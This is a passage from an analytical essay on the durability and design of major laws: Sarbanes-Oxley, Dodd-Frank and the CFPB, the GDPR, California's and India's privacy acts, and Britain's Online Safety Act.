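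*Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that exempt small companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some of them had weak controls that they failed to report, and the study estimates that they lost $719 million in earnings by leaving the problems unrepaired. Investors were also late to learn of $935 million in lost share value. This last figure measures a delay in bad news, so adding it to the others would overstate the harm. The earnings loss may also be overstated, because badly run companies might have earned less even with an auditor's help. The estimates still suggest that the exemption went too far for some companies, as Coffee would expect, even though the original rule was too burdensome for many, as Romano would.

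The broadest assessment is *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), in which Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers. They found that the act's costs were substantial, fell hardest on small companies and declined over time. Financial reporting seemed to have improved, but there was only weak evidence that the act was the cause. They considered the research inconclusive about the act's overall value to society. They also noted that the act and the institutions it created had survived almost intact.

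### The 2018 law and Silicon Valley Bank

Republicans tried to undo much of Dodd-Frank once they controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency in 2017. The House passed the Financial CHOICE Act that June without a Democratic vote, but its supporters had no way to reach 60 votes in the Senate, which never took it up. A narrower bill passed in 2018, by 67–31 in the Senate, with 17 votes from the Democratic caucus, and by 258–159 in the House, with 33 Democratic votes. It raised the threshold for stricter supervision of banks from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could decide which of the stricter rules to keep for banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion.

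The case for a higher threshold was reasonable. Barney Frank had said that $50 billion was too low because it covered banks whose failure would not threaten the whole system. Frank had by then joined the board of Signature Bank, one of the banks that benefited from the change. Signature failed in March 2023, two days after Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $210 billion in assets and many technology start-ups as customers.

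Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of the Silicon Valley Bank failure that April. Barr blamed the bank's managers first, for buying long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. He also found that supervisors had missed how serious some problems were and acted too slowly on the ones they found. He criticized how the Federal Reserve had carried out the 2018 law, saying its approach had lowered standards, made the rules more complicated and encouraged supervisors to be less assertive. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have had to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. By the review's estimate, it would have fallen 9 percent short of that requirement in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023.

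Barr had worked on Dodd-Frank at the Treasury and was not a neutral judge of its loosening. The shortfall also doesn't prove that the old rules would have saved the bank. The bank could have met the requirement by buying more government bonds, and its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. The review does establish that the Federal Reserve had discretion to keep stricter rules for a bank of this size and relaxed them. Some of the responsibility therefore belongs to the regulator rather than to the members of both parties who voted for the 2018 law.

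### The consumer bureau since 2025

The Democrats had designed the consumer bureau to survive a hostile Congress and president. It had separate funding and a single director whom the president could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court struck down the limit on dismissal in 2020, so a new president could change the bureau's leadership at once. In 2024 the court upheld the funding arrangement, but that ruling did not stop Congress from reducing the amount.

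Republicans did so in July 2025 through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget law that needed only a simple majority in the Senate and passed there by 51–50. A Senate committee had first tried to cut the bureau's maximum funding to zero. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on what a budget bill may contain, ruled against that and against a plan to abolish the accounting board that Sarbanes-Oxley had created. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Fed Transfers Funds to CFPB for Agency Operations* (2026), the final law lowered the cap from 12 percent to 6.5 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. That came to $466.8 million in fiscal 2026, compared with about $862 million at 12 percent.

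The bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, who is also President Trump's budget director, has asked for much less than the new cap allows. The administration first argued that the Federal Reserve had no money to give the bureau because it was running at a loss. A federal judge rejected that argument in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Admin Must Seek CFPB Funds From Fed, Judge Rules*. Vought then requested $145 million, as Banking Dive reported, and later $75.8 million. In the last request of the fiscal year, *Funds Transfer Request, FY 2026 Quarter 4*, Vought (2026) asked for $51.7 million and wrote that the bureau could do its job on "a significantly smaller budget". The three requests total $272.5 million, or 58 percent of the cap.

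Even so, the CFPB (2026) told an appeals court in March that the lower cap would force some staff cuts by the end of the year. Orrick's *En banc D.C. Circuit denies CFPB motion to modify stay* (2026) describes a plan to cut the bureau from 1,174 employees to 556. The court refused to let the bureau carry out the plan immediately, and an earlier injunction against dismantling the agency remains in force. The parties then agreed to pause litigation over the plan until 60 days after the Senate confirms a new director or until January 3, 2027, whichever comes first, according to Orrick's *District court grants partial stay of CFPB reduction-in-force litigation pending director confirmation* (2026). The bureau's finance chief has told the court that the bureau has enough money for its current staff.

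Trump's choice for director is Brian Johnson, a Capital One executive who was the bureau's deputy director during Trump's first term. A Senate committee approved the nomination 13 to 11 along party lines on September 17, and Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026) explains that the administration has paused its plans for mass dismissals so that Johnson can consider them. In early December the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson* (2026) was still urging senators to confirm him. If they do not act before the new Congress begins in January, a Senate with a Democratic majority will decide.

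The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has been largely inoperable since Trump returned to office, and much of its recent work has gone into undoing what it did before, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson* (2026). PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Rewrite CFPB Supervision and Enforcement Rules* (2026) reports that House Republicans introduced a bill in September to change the bureau's funding and powers, but the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the bureau, is so far still in force. Counting only repealed laws would make Dodd-Frank's consumer protections look durable even though the bureau does little to enforce them.

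*After Dodd-Frank*, a study from the University of California, argues that the politics of carrying out a financial reform matter as much as the politics of passing it. Its conclusions are more hopeful than Coffee's because it finds that small advocacy groups with expertise can compete effectively with industry lobbyists while regulators write rules. Those groups have much less influence when the head of the agency opposes the agency's work.

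### Section 1033 and the right to financial data

Section 1033 of Dodd-Frank requires financial companies to give customers their own account information in electronic form, under rules to be written by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Customers may want to share this information with other companies, a practice now called open banking. A budgeting app, for example, needs transaction data from several banks, and a new lender may want to check an applicant's income. Congress described the right in general terms in 2010 and set no deadline for the rules.

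The bureau began work in 2016 and finished in October 2024. Meanwhile, companies built the market without it. Many apps collected data by "screen scraping", in which customers give the app their bank passwords and its software logs in as them. Larger banks then set up direct connections that do not expose passwords. By 2024, at least 100 million Americans had let another company see their financial data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025).

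The 2024 rule covers banks with at least $850 million in assets and some other companies. They must supply two years of transaction data and may not charge for it. An app may use the data only for the service the customer requested. The largest companies were to comply by April 2026 and the smallest by April 2030. Banks generally opposed the rule, and financial technology companies generally favored it.

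A Kentucky bank and two banking associations sued on the day the bureau issued the rule. What followed is easiest to take in order:

- In May 2025 the bureau, under its new leadership, asked the court to throw out its own rule as unlawful. A trade group for financial technology companies stepped in to defend it.
- JPMorgan Chase told the firms that collect data for apps that it would start charging for access. In July the bureau changed course and promised to rewrite the rule instead.
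- In August it published 36 questions about a replacement. Payments Dive counted about 14,000 comments in reply, including one from Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator, who called section 1033 "a bright spot" of Dodd-Frank.
- The court then barred the bureau from enforcing the 2024 rule. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026) explains that the judge thought it probably went beyond the powers that Congress had granted.
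- In January 2026 the bureau dropped a plan to issue changes immediately and returned to the full process of proposal and public comment. Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Returns to Full Open-Banking Rewrite After Cash Infusion* (2026) attributes this largely to the money it had received after losing the funding case.
- In August it sent a new proposal to the White House for review, generally one of the last steps before publication, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026).

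Under the new version, as last described in June, banks would answer a certain number of requests for free and charge for the rest. Berry (2026), in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, reports that experts expect either the banks or the technology companies to sue, depending on how the fees work. Meanwhile, the 2024 rule has not been repealed, and state officials might argue that they can enforce it because the injunction binds only the bureau. Two bills in the New York legislature would create a similar right under state law, with no fees and wider coverage.

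Section 1033 has a mixed record on covering new technology. Its wording was general enough to apply to apps and data connections that hardly existed in 2010, but it did not say who pays for the connection or settle whether an app counts as the customer's "representative". Banks and technology companies have been fighting over these questions, and sixteen years after the law passed, customers still have no federal rule that the bureau can enforce.

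Party control explains only part of this. The bureau took eight years to write the rule, under presidents of both parties, and American Banker's *Court halts compliance with CFPB's final open banking rule* notes that lawmakers from both parties supported the 2024 version. The change of president in 2025 halted the rule, but the Republican administration then wanted to please both banks and the technology and cryptocurrency companies that opposed them over fees. The fees divide these industries far more than they divide Republicans from Democrats.

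### Party control and crisis

Because both laws followed a crisis, comparing them cannot show how a crisis affects a law. It does show that divided government may do little to restrain Congress during a crisis. Hamilton's defense of vetoes assumed that separate bodies would examine a bill from different positions. In July 2002, both chambers and the president were reacting to the same scandal, four months before an election. Each could still have blocked Sarbanes-Oxley, but none wanted to. The number of House members voting no fell from 90 in April to 3 in July, even as the bill became stricter.

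These two laws don't support the prediction that one-party laws contain more mistakes. Nearly everyone in Congress voted for section 404 with no exemption for small companies, and regulators began postponing it for those companies before it took effect. Democrats set the $50 billion threshold for banks with almost no Republican votes, and eight years later many of them agreed that it was too low. In both cases Congress imposed heavy requirements on companies too small to justify them, and later relaxed those requirements with votes from both parties.

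Dodd-Frank has since met more opposition than Sarbanes-Oxley, as defenders of broad agreement would expect. Republicans made repealing it a party cause, which they never did with the earlier law. Democrats in 2010 also acted much as Stephenson's model predicts, using a rare period of control to pass an ambitious law that later deadlock would protect. Deadlock did protect it from the 2017 repeal bill, but was less effective against a budget law that needed only 51 Senate votes and a president who could replace the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

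The 2010 vote does not explain all of this. Congress has left most of Dodd-Frank in place, and the accounting board, which began with almost unanimous support, needed the parliamentarian's ruling to survive in 2025. The contents of the two laws also matter. Sarbanes-Oxley gave the accounting industry, which had once fought reform, a steady source of fees and therefore a reason to defend part of the law. The consumer bureau mostly imposes costs on the companies it regulates, and it benefits the scattered and badly organized public that Coffee described.

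## Data protection: the European GDPR, California and India

Data protection laws govern what companies and public bodies may do with information about people. Three prominent ones varied much more in how long they took to pass than the two financial reforms did. The European Union took over four years to pass its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). California legislators passed a privacy act in a week in 2018, and India's Parliament passed one in six days in 2023.

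The GDPR applies to almost every organization that handles the personal data of people in the EU, including foreign companies that sell to them or track them. An organization needs one of six legal grounds to use the data, such as the person's consent or a contract. People can see the data held about them, correct it and in many cases demand its deletion. The regulation replaced a 1995 directive, which each member state had turned into its own national law.

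### Four years in Brussels

When the European Commission proposed the GDPR on January 25, 2012, privacy regulators welcomed it as a large improvement on the 1995 rules. Technology companies set out to weaken it. *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (Rossi, 2018) describes how they hired people who knew Brussels well, including a former German member of the European Parliament who led Facebook's team. By May 2013 the lead committee had received more than 3,000 amendments, and the total later approached 4,000. Jan Philipp Albrecht, the Green member who served as Parliament's rapporteur, said companies were behind more than 80 percent of the amendments suggested by outsiders. He feared the new law would be weaker than the old one.

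National governments were divided too. Several told the Council that the draft was too prescriptive, and Rossi, drawing on interviews in Brussels, identified Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom as fierce opponents. In early June 2013 Viviane Reding, the commissioner in charge, was promising only that protection would not fall below the 1995 level.

Within a day of that promise, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents described how the agency collected data from Google, Facebook and other American companies. Rossi counted articles about internet privacy in leading newspapers from the five largest EU countries and found that coverage tripled. He argues that companies have the most influence when voters are not paying attention, because politicians then rely on the companies' expertise. Once voters were paying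 attention, the companies looked like partners in American spying. The committee approved a stricter text that October with one vote against, and the full Parliament backed it in March 2014 with 621 votes in favor.

Article 48 shows the change especially clearly. According to EFF, an American digital rights group, European campaigners had supported an article in a leaked early draft that was meant to stop US companies from retrieving Europeans' data without European oversight. The Commission left that article out of its official proposal. Parliament put it back after the Snowden disclosures, and the final law included a softer version.

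Rossi's argument from timing is persuasive, but he has no comparison case, and the Commission's draft was already strict before the Snowden disclosures. A legislature able to pass that draft in 2012 might have produced a strong law without them. The long negotiation gave companies 16 months to weaken the bill, but by luck it also lasted long enough for the scandal to strengthen it. Hamilton defended vetoes because he expected several bodies to catch one another's mistakes. Here the delay mattered because it exposed the bill to outside events, which could have strengthened or weakened it.

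The disclosures did less to hurry the Council, which still had no position when Parliament voted. According to Bloomberg BNA, ministers worked through the text under rotating presidencies, making non-binding agreements one topic at a time, until they settled a full position on June 15, 2015. Trilogue negotiations ran from June 24 to December 15, according to a timetable from Albrecht's group, Greens/EFA. EDRi's *Data protection package concluded* (2015) put the time from launch to deal at 1,420 days. Parliament gave its final approval on April 14, 2016, and the law began to apply on May 25, 2018.

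### How bargaining changed the fines and the regulators

The Commission had proposed fines of up to 2 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Parliament wanted 5 percent, and the Council preferred 2. Casert (2015) reported in *EU gets provisional deal on data protection rules* that they settled on 4 percent for the most serious violations, which Albrecht said could mean billions for a global internet company. The compromise doubled the maximum fine in the original proposal, which counts against the expectation that bargaining weakens a law.

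The negotiators also changed who would enforce the law. Under the Commission's plan, a company would answer to a single regulator for all its EU operations, the one in the country of its main European base, which for Facebook and Google was Ireland. The Council's lawyers objected that a person in Austria might have to pursue a complaint through a foreign regulator and foreign courts. Eurozine's *On data protection* names a central European authority as one of the major sticking points between Parliament and the member states. On November 20, 2015, less than four weeks before the deal, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015) still listed the chapters on regulators, cooperation between them, and penalties for further negotiation.

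The compromise kept a lead regulator but gave the others a say. A cross-border case now goes through these steps:

1. The lead regulator investigates and sends a draft decision to every other regulator concerned.
2. The others have four weeks to object.
3. If the lead regulator rejects an objection, the case goes to the European Data Protection Board, where all the national regulators sit.
4. The board decides the disputed points, normally by a two-thirds vote, and the lead regulator must follow its ruling.

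In effect, the member states built their own veto problem into enforcement. The GDPR also left dozens of details to national law. For example, negotiators could not agree on the age at which children can consent to online services using their data, so they set it at 16 and let each country lower it to as low as 13.

### California's week

Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, spent about $3 million on a ballot measure that would give Californians new rights over their data. More than 600,000 people signed the petition, easily enough to put it on the November 2018 ballot. Technology and telephone companies had begun funding a campaign against it, but they had reason to prefer a statute, which would be easier to amend. California legislators can amend a voter-approved measure only on the terms it sets, and this one required a large supermajority. The measure would also have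 let people sue companies over a much wider range of violations.

Mactaggart offered to withdraw the measure if the legislature passed an acceptable bill by the June 28 deadline. On June 21, legislators replaced the text of an old bill about internet providers with the California Consumer Privacy Act. Both chambers passed it unanimously on June 28, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it that afternoon. The act lets people find out what a company has collected about them, have it deleted and stop the company from selling it. People can sue only over certain data breaches, and the state attorney general enforces the rest.

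Democrats controlled both chambers and the governorship, so they formally needed no one else's agreement and faced no deadline, but a private citizen was able to set a deadline and reject their terms. The unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence that legislators agreed about privacy. Many of them, and many of the companies, were choosing the version that would be easier to change later.

California's legislators started changing the act almost at once. In August 2018 the attorney general, Xavier Becerra, warned that one of the penalty provisions was probably unconstitutional because it altered an earlier law that voters had passed. The legislature corrected it in September, along with some drafting errors, and postponed enforcement by up to six months. Several more amendments followed in 2019. The 2018 text let a company charge a different price to people who kept their data private, provided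 that the difference reflected the value of the data "to the consumer". Legislators had meant its value to the business, and one of the amendments corrected the wording. Another postponed most of the act's duties toward employees.

Hardly anyone had estimated the cost of the act before the vote. Fourteen months later, the *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* that consultants at Berkeley Economic Advising and Research (2019) prepared for the state estimated that compliance would initially cost up to $55 billion, or about 1.8 percent of California's economic output. That figure depends on assumptions about how many companies the act covered and what each would spend, so it is closer to an upper bound than a measurement.

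The act took effect on January 1, 2020. Mactaggart, who thought companies would keep persuading legislators to weaken it, had already proposed a second ballot measure, Proposition 24. Voters approved it that November with 56 percent of the vote. It added a right to correct data and limits on the use of sensitive data such as health records, and it created a privacy agency. It also lets the legislature amend the law by a simple majority, but only in ways that further its purpose of protecting privacy.

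Legislators used that power in 2024 to specify that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of reproducing it. The privacy agency has since written rules for companies that use automated systems to make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. Companies must comply starting in January 2027. Defenders of strong majorities predict this kind of updating, although California's voters allowed legislators to amend the law only in ways that further its purpose of protecting privacy.

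### India's six days after five years of drafts

In 2017 India's Supreme Court recognized privacy as a fundamental right. In July 2018 a committee led by a retired judge, B. N. Srikrishna, published a draft data protection law. The government introduced its own version in December 2019. A committee of both houses of Parliament studied that bill for two years and proposed 81 amendments. The government withdrew it in August 2022, saying it would write a simpler one, and asked for public comments on a new draft that November.

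India's government introduced the Digital Personal Data Protection Bill on August 3, 2023. The lower house passed it on August 7 and the upper house on August 9, both by voice vote. Prime Minister Narendra Modi's party had a majority in the lower house. In the upper house, his coalition was slightly short of a majority but could count on friendly regional parties, and much of the opposition had walked out over another issue. No parliamentary committee examined the new text.

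The act has 44 sections, compared with 98 clauses in the 2019 bill. It is short partly because the government dropped so much:

- The 2019 bill gave extra protection to sensitive data, such as health and financial records. The act treats all personal data alike.
- People lost the proposed right to move their data to another service, and the act gives them no right to compensation when a company breaks the rules.
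- Companies no longer have to store certain data in India. They may send it to any country that the government has not restricted.
- The 2019 bill created a regulator with power to write rules. The act replaces it with a Data Protection Board that hears cases and imposes penalties, and the government appoints the board's members for two-year terms.

India's act leaves about two dozen matters to government rules, including how companies must report breaches and how they must verify a parent's consent. Ministers can exempt any state agency on grounds such as security or public order, and for the first five years they can exempt any company or class of companies from any provision. This delegation helps explain why the bill passed so quickly, since Parliament left most of the hard questions to the government.

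Answering them took the government much longer than passing the bill. It published draft rules in January 2025 and final rules that November, to take effect in phases. The rules on consent managers, companies that help people give and withdraw consent, took effect on November 13, 2026. Applicants must be Indian companies with a net worth of at least 20 million rupees, according to the news agency IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026). The main duties begin on May 13, 2027, according to Sharma's *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock*, which addresses companies that have yet to prepare.

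The board has also been slow to appear. Chaudhary (2026), in *India's Data Protection Board*, complained in August that courts were referring people to a body that existed only in law. In late November, with applications from consent managers open, Verma (2026), in *DPDP Dilemma*, was still asking whether the board was ready for them. The government has meanwhile had to clarify parts of the law. India Briefing (2026), in *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India*, reports on an order covering data audits and consent for children and people with disabilities. The government issued it under a clause that lets ministers remove "difficulties" without a new vote in Parliament.

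Counting from the first official draft rather than the final bill reverses the order of the two national-scale laws:

| | Introduction to final adoption | Main duties begin | First official draft to main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Over four years | May 2018 | Six years and four months |
| California's 2018 act | One week from the new text | January 2020 | 18 months |
| India's 2023 act | Six days | May 2027 | Almost nine years |

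The Indian government's majority let it pass a bill quickly once it had decided what it wanted, but deciding took five years, and veto players did not cause most of that delay.

### What the GDPR has changed

Companies had to comply with the GDPR from a single known date, which helps economists study it. But the law applies to so many companies around the world that it is hard to find a comparison group it doesn't affect.

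The largest reported harm concerns smartphone apps. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following months. Their economic model implies that consumers lost about a third of the benefit they would otherwise have gained from apps, not counting any value from privacy. Nearly every developer in the store could have European users, so the study relies mainly on changes over time, and Google was tightening its own rules in the same period. The fall in new apps is more worrying than the loss of existing ones, because many of the lost apps had few users and nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed.

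Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect. The first version of their study, *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), found that the number of European deals fell by 17.6 percent relative to American ones, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 percent. The youngest companies suffered most. Comparing the two regions removes worldwide trends, but it can't distinguish a European slump from an American investment boom. The data also cover only the first few months, when investors knew least about how strictly regulators would act.

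Madison's fear that new rules favor large, well-informed companies has some support. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside companies that more than 27,000 popular websites used for advertising, traffic measurement and similar services. A week after the GDPR took effect, websites were using 15 percent fewer of these suppliers, and concentration among them had risen by 17 percent, mostly because Google and Facebook lost less business than their smaller rivals. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, but concentration remained higher in advertising, where regulators were paying most attention.

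Other studies found gains for privacy. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) used records from a company that tracks visitors to travel websites. After the GDPR made it easier to refuse tracking, the company could see 12.5 percent fewer people, though it could follow the rest for longer. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer and colleagues, 2024) compared European and American customers of a large cloud-computing provider. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European companies stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less computing than if they had followed the American trend. A company that keeps less data has less to lose in a breach, although some of the missing data would have been useful and harmless.

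The consent rules have worked less well. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) examined the pop-up banners that ask visitors to accept tracking. Only 11.8 percent of the banners studied on popular British websites met a minimal reading of the law. In an experiment, removing the "reject" button from a banner's first page raised the share of people who consented by over 20 percentage points, so website designers could produce consent that people would not otherwise have given.

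In 2012 the Commission forecast that a single set of rules would save businesses €2.3 billion a year. None of these studies tests that figure directly, but together they make it look optimistic, especially for small companies. They do not show that the law's costs exceeded its benefits, because nobody has convincingly estimated how much people gained by being tracked less.

### Slow cross-border enforcement

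On the day the GDPR began to apply, the Austrian campaign group noyb complained that Facebook was forcing users to accept targeted advertising. The case went to the Irish regulator, which sent a draft decision to the other regulators in October 2021. The Irish regulator accepted Facebook's legal argument and proposed a fine of between €28 million and €36 million for failing to explain its practices clearly. Several regulators objected, and in December 2022 the European Data Protection Board overruled Ireland on the main legal point. The final fine, announced in January 2023, was €210 million.

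The complaint took more than four and a half years to resolve. Most of the delay came from relying on the regulator where the company was based, a feature of the Commission's original plan that survived the negotiations. Over three years passed before the Irish regulator shared its draft. The objection procedure that the Council had insisted on then added about 15 months and produced a stricter ruling. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties calculated in *Europe's Enforcement Paralysis* (2021) that 98 percent of the major cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved, a count that the Irish regulator disputed.

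The EU has now legislated on the problem without rewriting the GDPR. The Commission proposed a separate regulation on enforcement procedure in July 2023, and Parliament and the Council adopted it in late 2025. It gives regulators 15 months to prepare a draft decision in a typical cross-border case, with extensions for complex ones. The regulation applies from April 2027, almost nine years after the GDPR took effect, although the GDPR's negotiators could have written such a deadline into the original law.

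### Comparing the three laws

| | GDPR | California | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Durability** | Strong so far: main provisions still in force, with amendments pending | Mixed: voters rewrote the act ten months after it took effect but kept and extended its main rights | Unknown until its main duties begin |
| **Calibration** | Mixed: less tracking and stored data, but fewer new apps and a heavier burden on small companies | Uncertain: a high forecast of costs and little good evidence on benefits | Unknown |
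| **Workable text** | Mixed: no major repair before it took effect, but weak consent rules and slow enforcement | Weak at first: two rounds of repair before it took effect | Doubtful: ministers had to clarify it before most duties began |
| **Ability to cover new technology** | Good: Italy's regulator applied it to ChatGPT within months of the chatbot's release | Good: legislators and the agency have extended it to AI | Potentially good, but dependent on ministers |

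California's early repairs are the best evidence here that haste causes errors. Legislators had seven days, and an ordinary committee hearing would probably have caught the pricing mistake. But the legislature fixed that mistake before it harmed anyone, whereas the EU took years to deal with a much more serious fault in enforcement. Legislative friction seems to have improved the GDPR's original text but delayed its repair.

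India's problems have less to do with speed than with the government's secure majority, which gave it little reason to limit its own power. Longer debate might have exposed how broad the exemptions were, but the 2019 bill would also have let ministers exempt state agencies, and a two-year committee inquiry did not remove that power. The Indian act may last because it gives ministers so much discretion that they will rarely need to amend it.

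### Why the GDPR has lasted

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. Its supporters expected it to save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Parliament approved the changes to the AI Act quickly, in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), but the changes to the GDPR have moved more slowly.

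The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, on which every duty in the GDPR depends. Under its proposal, information would not count as personal for one organization merely because another could use it to identify someone. Governments resisted this from February 2026, and on October 21 the Council agreed on a position that keeps the existing definition. The Council's position would still permit some use of sensitive data to train AI models, with safeguards, and would reduce the number of cookie banners, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

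Parliament has not settled its position, so trilogue negotiations cannot begin. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, which noyb's *Ranking* scores by whether they strengthen or weaken privacy. In early December, *Digital Omnibus*, from the main Swedish business confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that talks had paused because the largest group, the European People's Party, was divided. The arguments resemble those of 2013. Duffy (2026), in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, accuses technology companies of a massive lobbying campaign with German and Irish support. Turki (2026), in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*, notes that the Commission had not carried out a full impact assessment. Businesses, by contrast, find the reform too slow, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*.

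The Council's decision to keep the definition is some evidence that governments value the law, since they could have accepted the proposal to change it. But a change needs a qualified majority, so a law can survive even if most governments would prefer a different one.

The history of the ePrivacy Directive suggests that the GDPR's age alone is almost no evidence of how well it is designed. The directive, passed in 2002, governs cookies and is the source of many of the banners that Europeans dislike. The Commission proposed a replacement in January 2017 but gave up after the institutions had argued about it for eight years. The directive, which can only be replaced under the same rules as the GDPR, remained in force even though nearly everyone agreed that it was out of date.

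Britain offers a better test, because it kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU and could then change it without negotiating with 27 other governments. In 2022 a Conservative minister promised to replace it with a British system. Her party had a large Commons majority, but the bill it introduced was much more modest and ran out of time before the 2024 election. The Labour government's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened some rules, including those on automated decisions, but left the main rights and duties in place. Conservative and Labour governments both had the votes to abandon the GDPR but chose to keep most of it.

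This is evidence of good design, but the British government also had strong reasons to keep the GDPR even if it disliked the rules. The EU allows personal data to flow freely to Britain only while it judges British protection to be essentially equivalent to its own, so repealing the GDPR could have made ordinary trade with Europe more expensive. Companies had also already paid to comply.

Companies' behavior could help distinguish between these explanations. Where Britain has relaxed a duty that does not affect data flows from the EU, researchers could check whether companies with only British customers still meet it. If most do, the duty probably costs them little or is useful to them. If they stop at once and complaints and breaches do not rise, Europe kept the duty mainly because it was hard to remove. A rise in complaints or breaches would suggest that the duty had been protecting people.

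## Online safety laws in Britain and Australia

After leaving the European Union, Britain could write its own internet law without bargaining with other governments. The Conservatives had a large majority in the House of Commons from December 2019, but their Online Safety Act took four and a half years from the first full plan to final approval. Australia's Labor government held only about a third of Senate seats when it proposed banning under-16s from social media accounts in November 2024, but Parliament passed the law in eight days.

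The British act covers search engines and most websites and apps where people can post things for others to see. These services must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and they must protect children from some legal content, such as posts that encourage self-harm. Pornography sites must check their visitors' ages. Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes detailed codes and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

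The Australian law is much narrower. It amended the existing Online Safety Act to require large social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. The eSafety Commissioner, an existing regulator, enforces this duty.

### Why a large majority took four and a half years

The British government published a strategy paper in 2017, a white paper in 2019 and a draft bill in 2021, according to Bernard (2023), in *UK Online Safety Bill Enters Final Stages*. Almost two-thirds of the time between the white paper and the finished act passed before there was a bill for Parliament to debate:

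| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| White paper to draft bill | April 2019 to May 2021 | 25 months |
| Draft bill to introduction | May 2021 to March 2022 | 10 months |
| House of Commons | March 2022 to January 2023 | 10 months |
| House of Lords | January to September 2023 | Nearly 8 months |
| Last exchanges and royal assent | September to October 2023 | 7 weeks |

Some of the early delay had little to do with the policy, because ministers were occupied with leaving the EU, then a general election and then the pandemic. They also spent part of the time consulting the public and, in 2021, having a committee of both houses examine the draft bill.

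Turmoil inside the governing party caused most of the delay, and the opposition caused very little. In *The Pocket Online Safety Bill*, a lawyer's critical account, Smith (2023) describes attacks on the bill from every direction but notes that it enjoyed "almost universal cross-party Parliamentary support". Boris Johnson announced his resignation as prime minister in July 2022, when the Commons was about to begin the bill's report stage. MPs debated it for one day that month and did not return to it until December, after Liz Truss had replaced Johnson and Rishi Sunak had replaced Truss.

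The changes of leader mattered because Conservatives disagreed about the bill. While running to succeed Johnson, Kemi Badenoch called part of it "legislating for hurt feelings". Other Conservatives wanted it tougher. Kennedys' *Online Safety Bill* recounts that in January 2023 almost 50 of them backed a proposal to make technology executives criminally liable for failing to protect children, and that the government gave way. The rebels could have defeated the government with Labour's votes.

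Tsebelis counts Britain as having a single veto player, but the governing party acts as one only when its members agree or obey their leaders. Conservatives did neither on online safety, so a prime minister with a large majority had to negotiate with two groups in the party that wanted opposite changes, and each new prime minister started again.

The bill then spent more than seven months in the House of Lords, where the government had no majority. UK Parliament's *Online Safety Bill completes passage through parliament* (2023) dates the Lords stages from January 18 to September 6. Most of that time was spent on detailed work on the text, unlike during the pause in 2022.

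### What the delay changed

The 2021 draft of the Online Safety Bill would have required the largest platforms to assess the risks from kinds of content that ministers named as legal but harmful to adults, and to state in their terms of service how they would treat each kind. Platforms could have chosen to allow such content, but critics expected them to delete lawful posts to stay out of trouble. Holyrood's *Overview the Online Safety Bill* records a common complaint that harmful content bad enough to regulate should simply be illegal.

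Sunak's government removed these duties in November 2022. Instead, the largest platforms must give adults tools to filter what they see, and may remove legal content only where their own terms allow it. This was one of the largest changes to a bill that took years, but it went back to a Commons committee for only three sittings over two days in December, according to Today's Family Lawyer's *House of Commons overview of Online Safety Bill*. The same committee had held 17 sittings on the earlier text, as the stage dates in the official notes to the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) show.

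People who value free speech see removing the clauses as the best result of the delay. Opponents of the removal point to the riots of summer 2024, which began after false claims about a murder suspect spread online. A Commons committee concluded in July 2025 that the Online Safety Act would have made little difference to the spread of those claims even if it had been fully in force. But the removed clauses might not have helped either, since a platform could have complied by announcing that it would leave false claims up.

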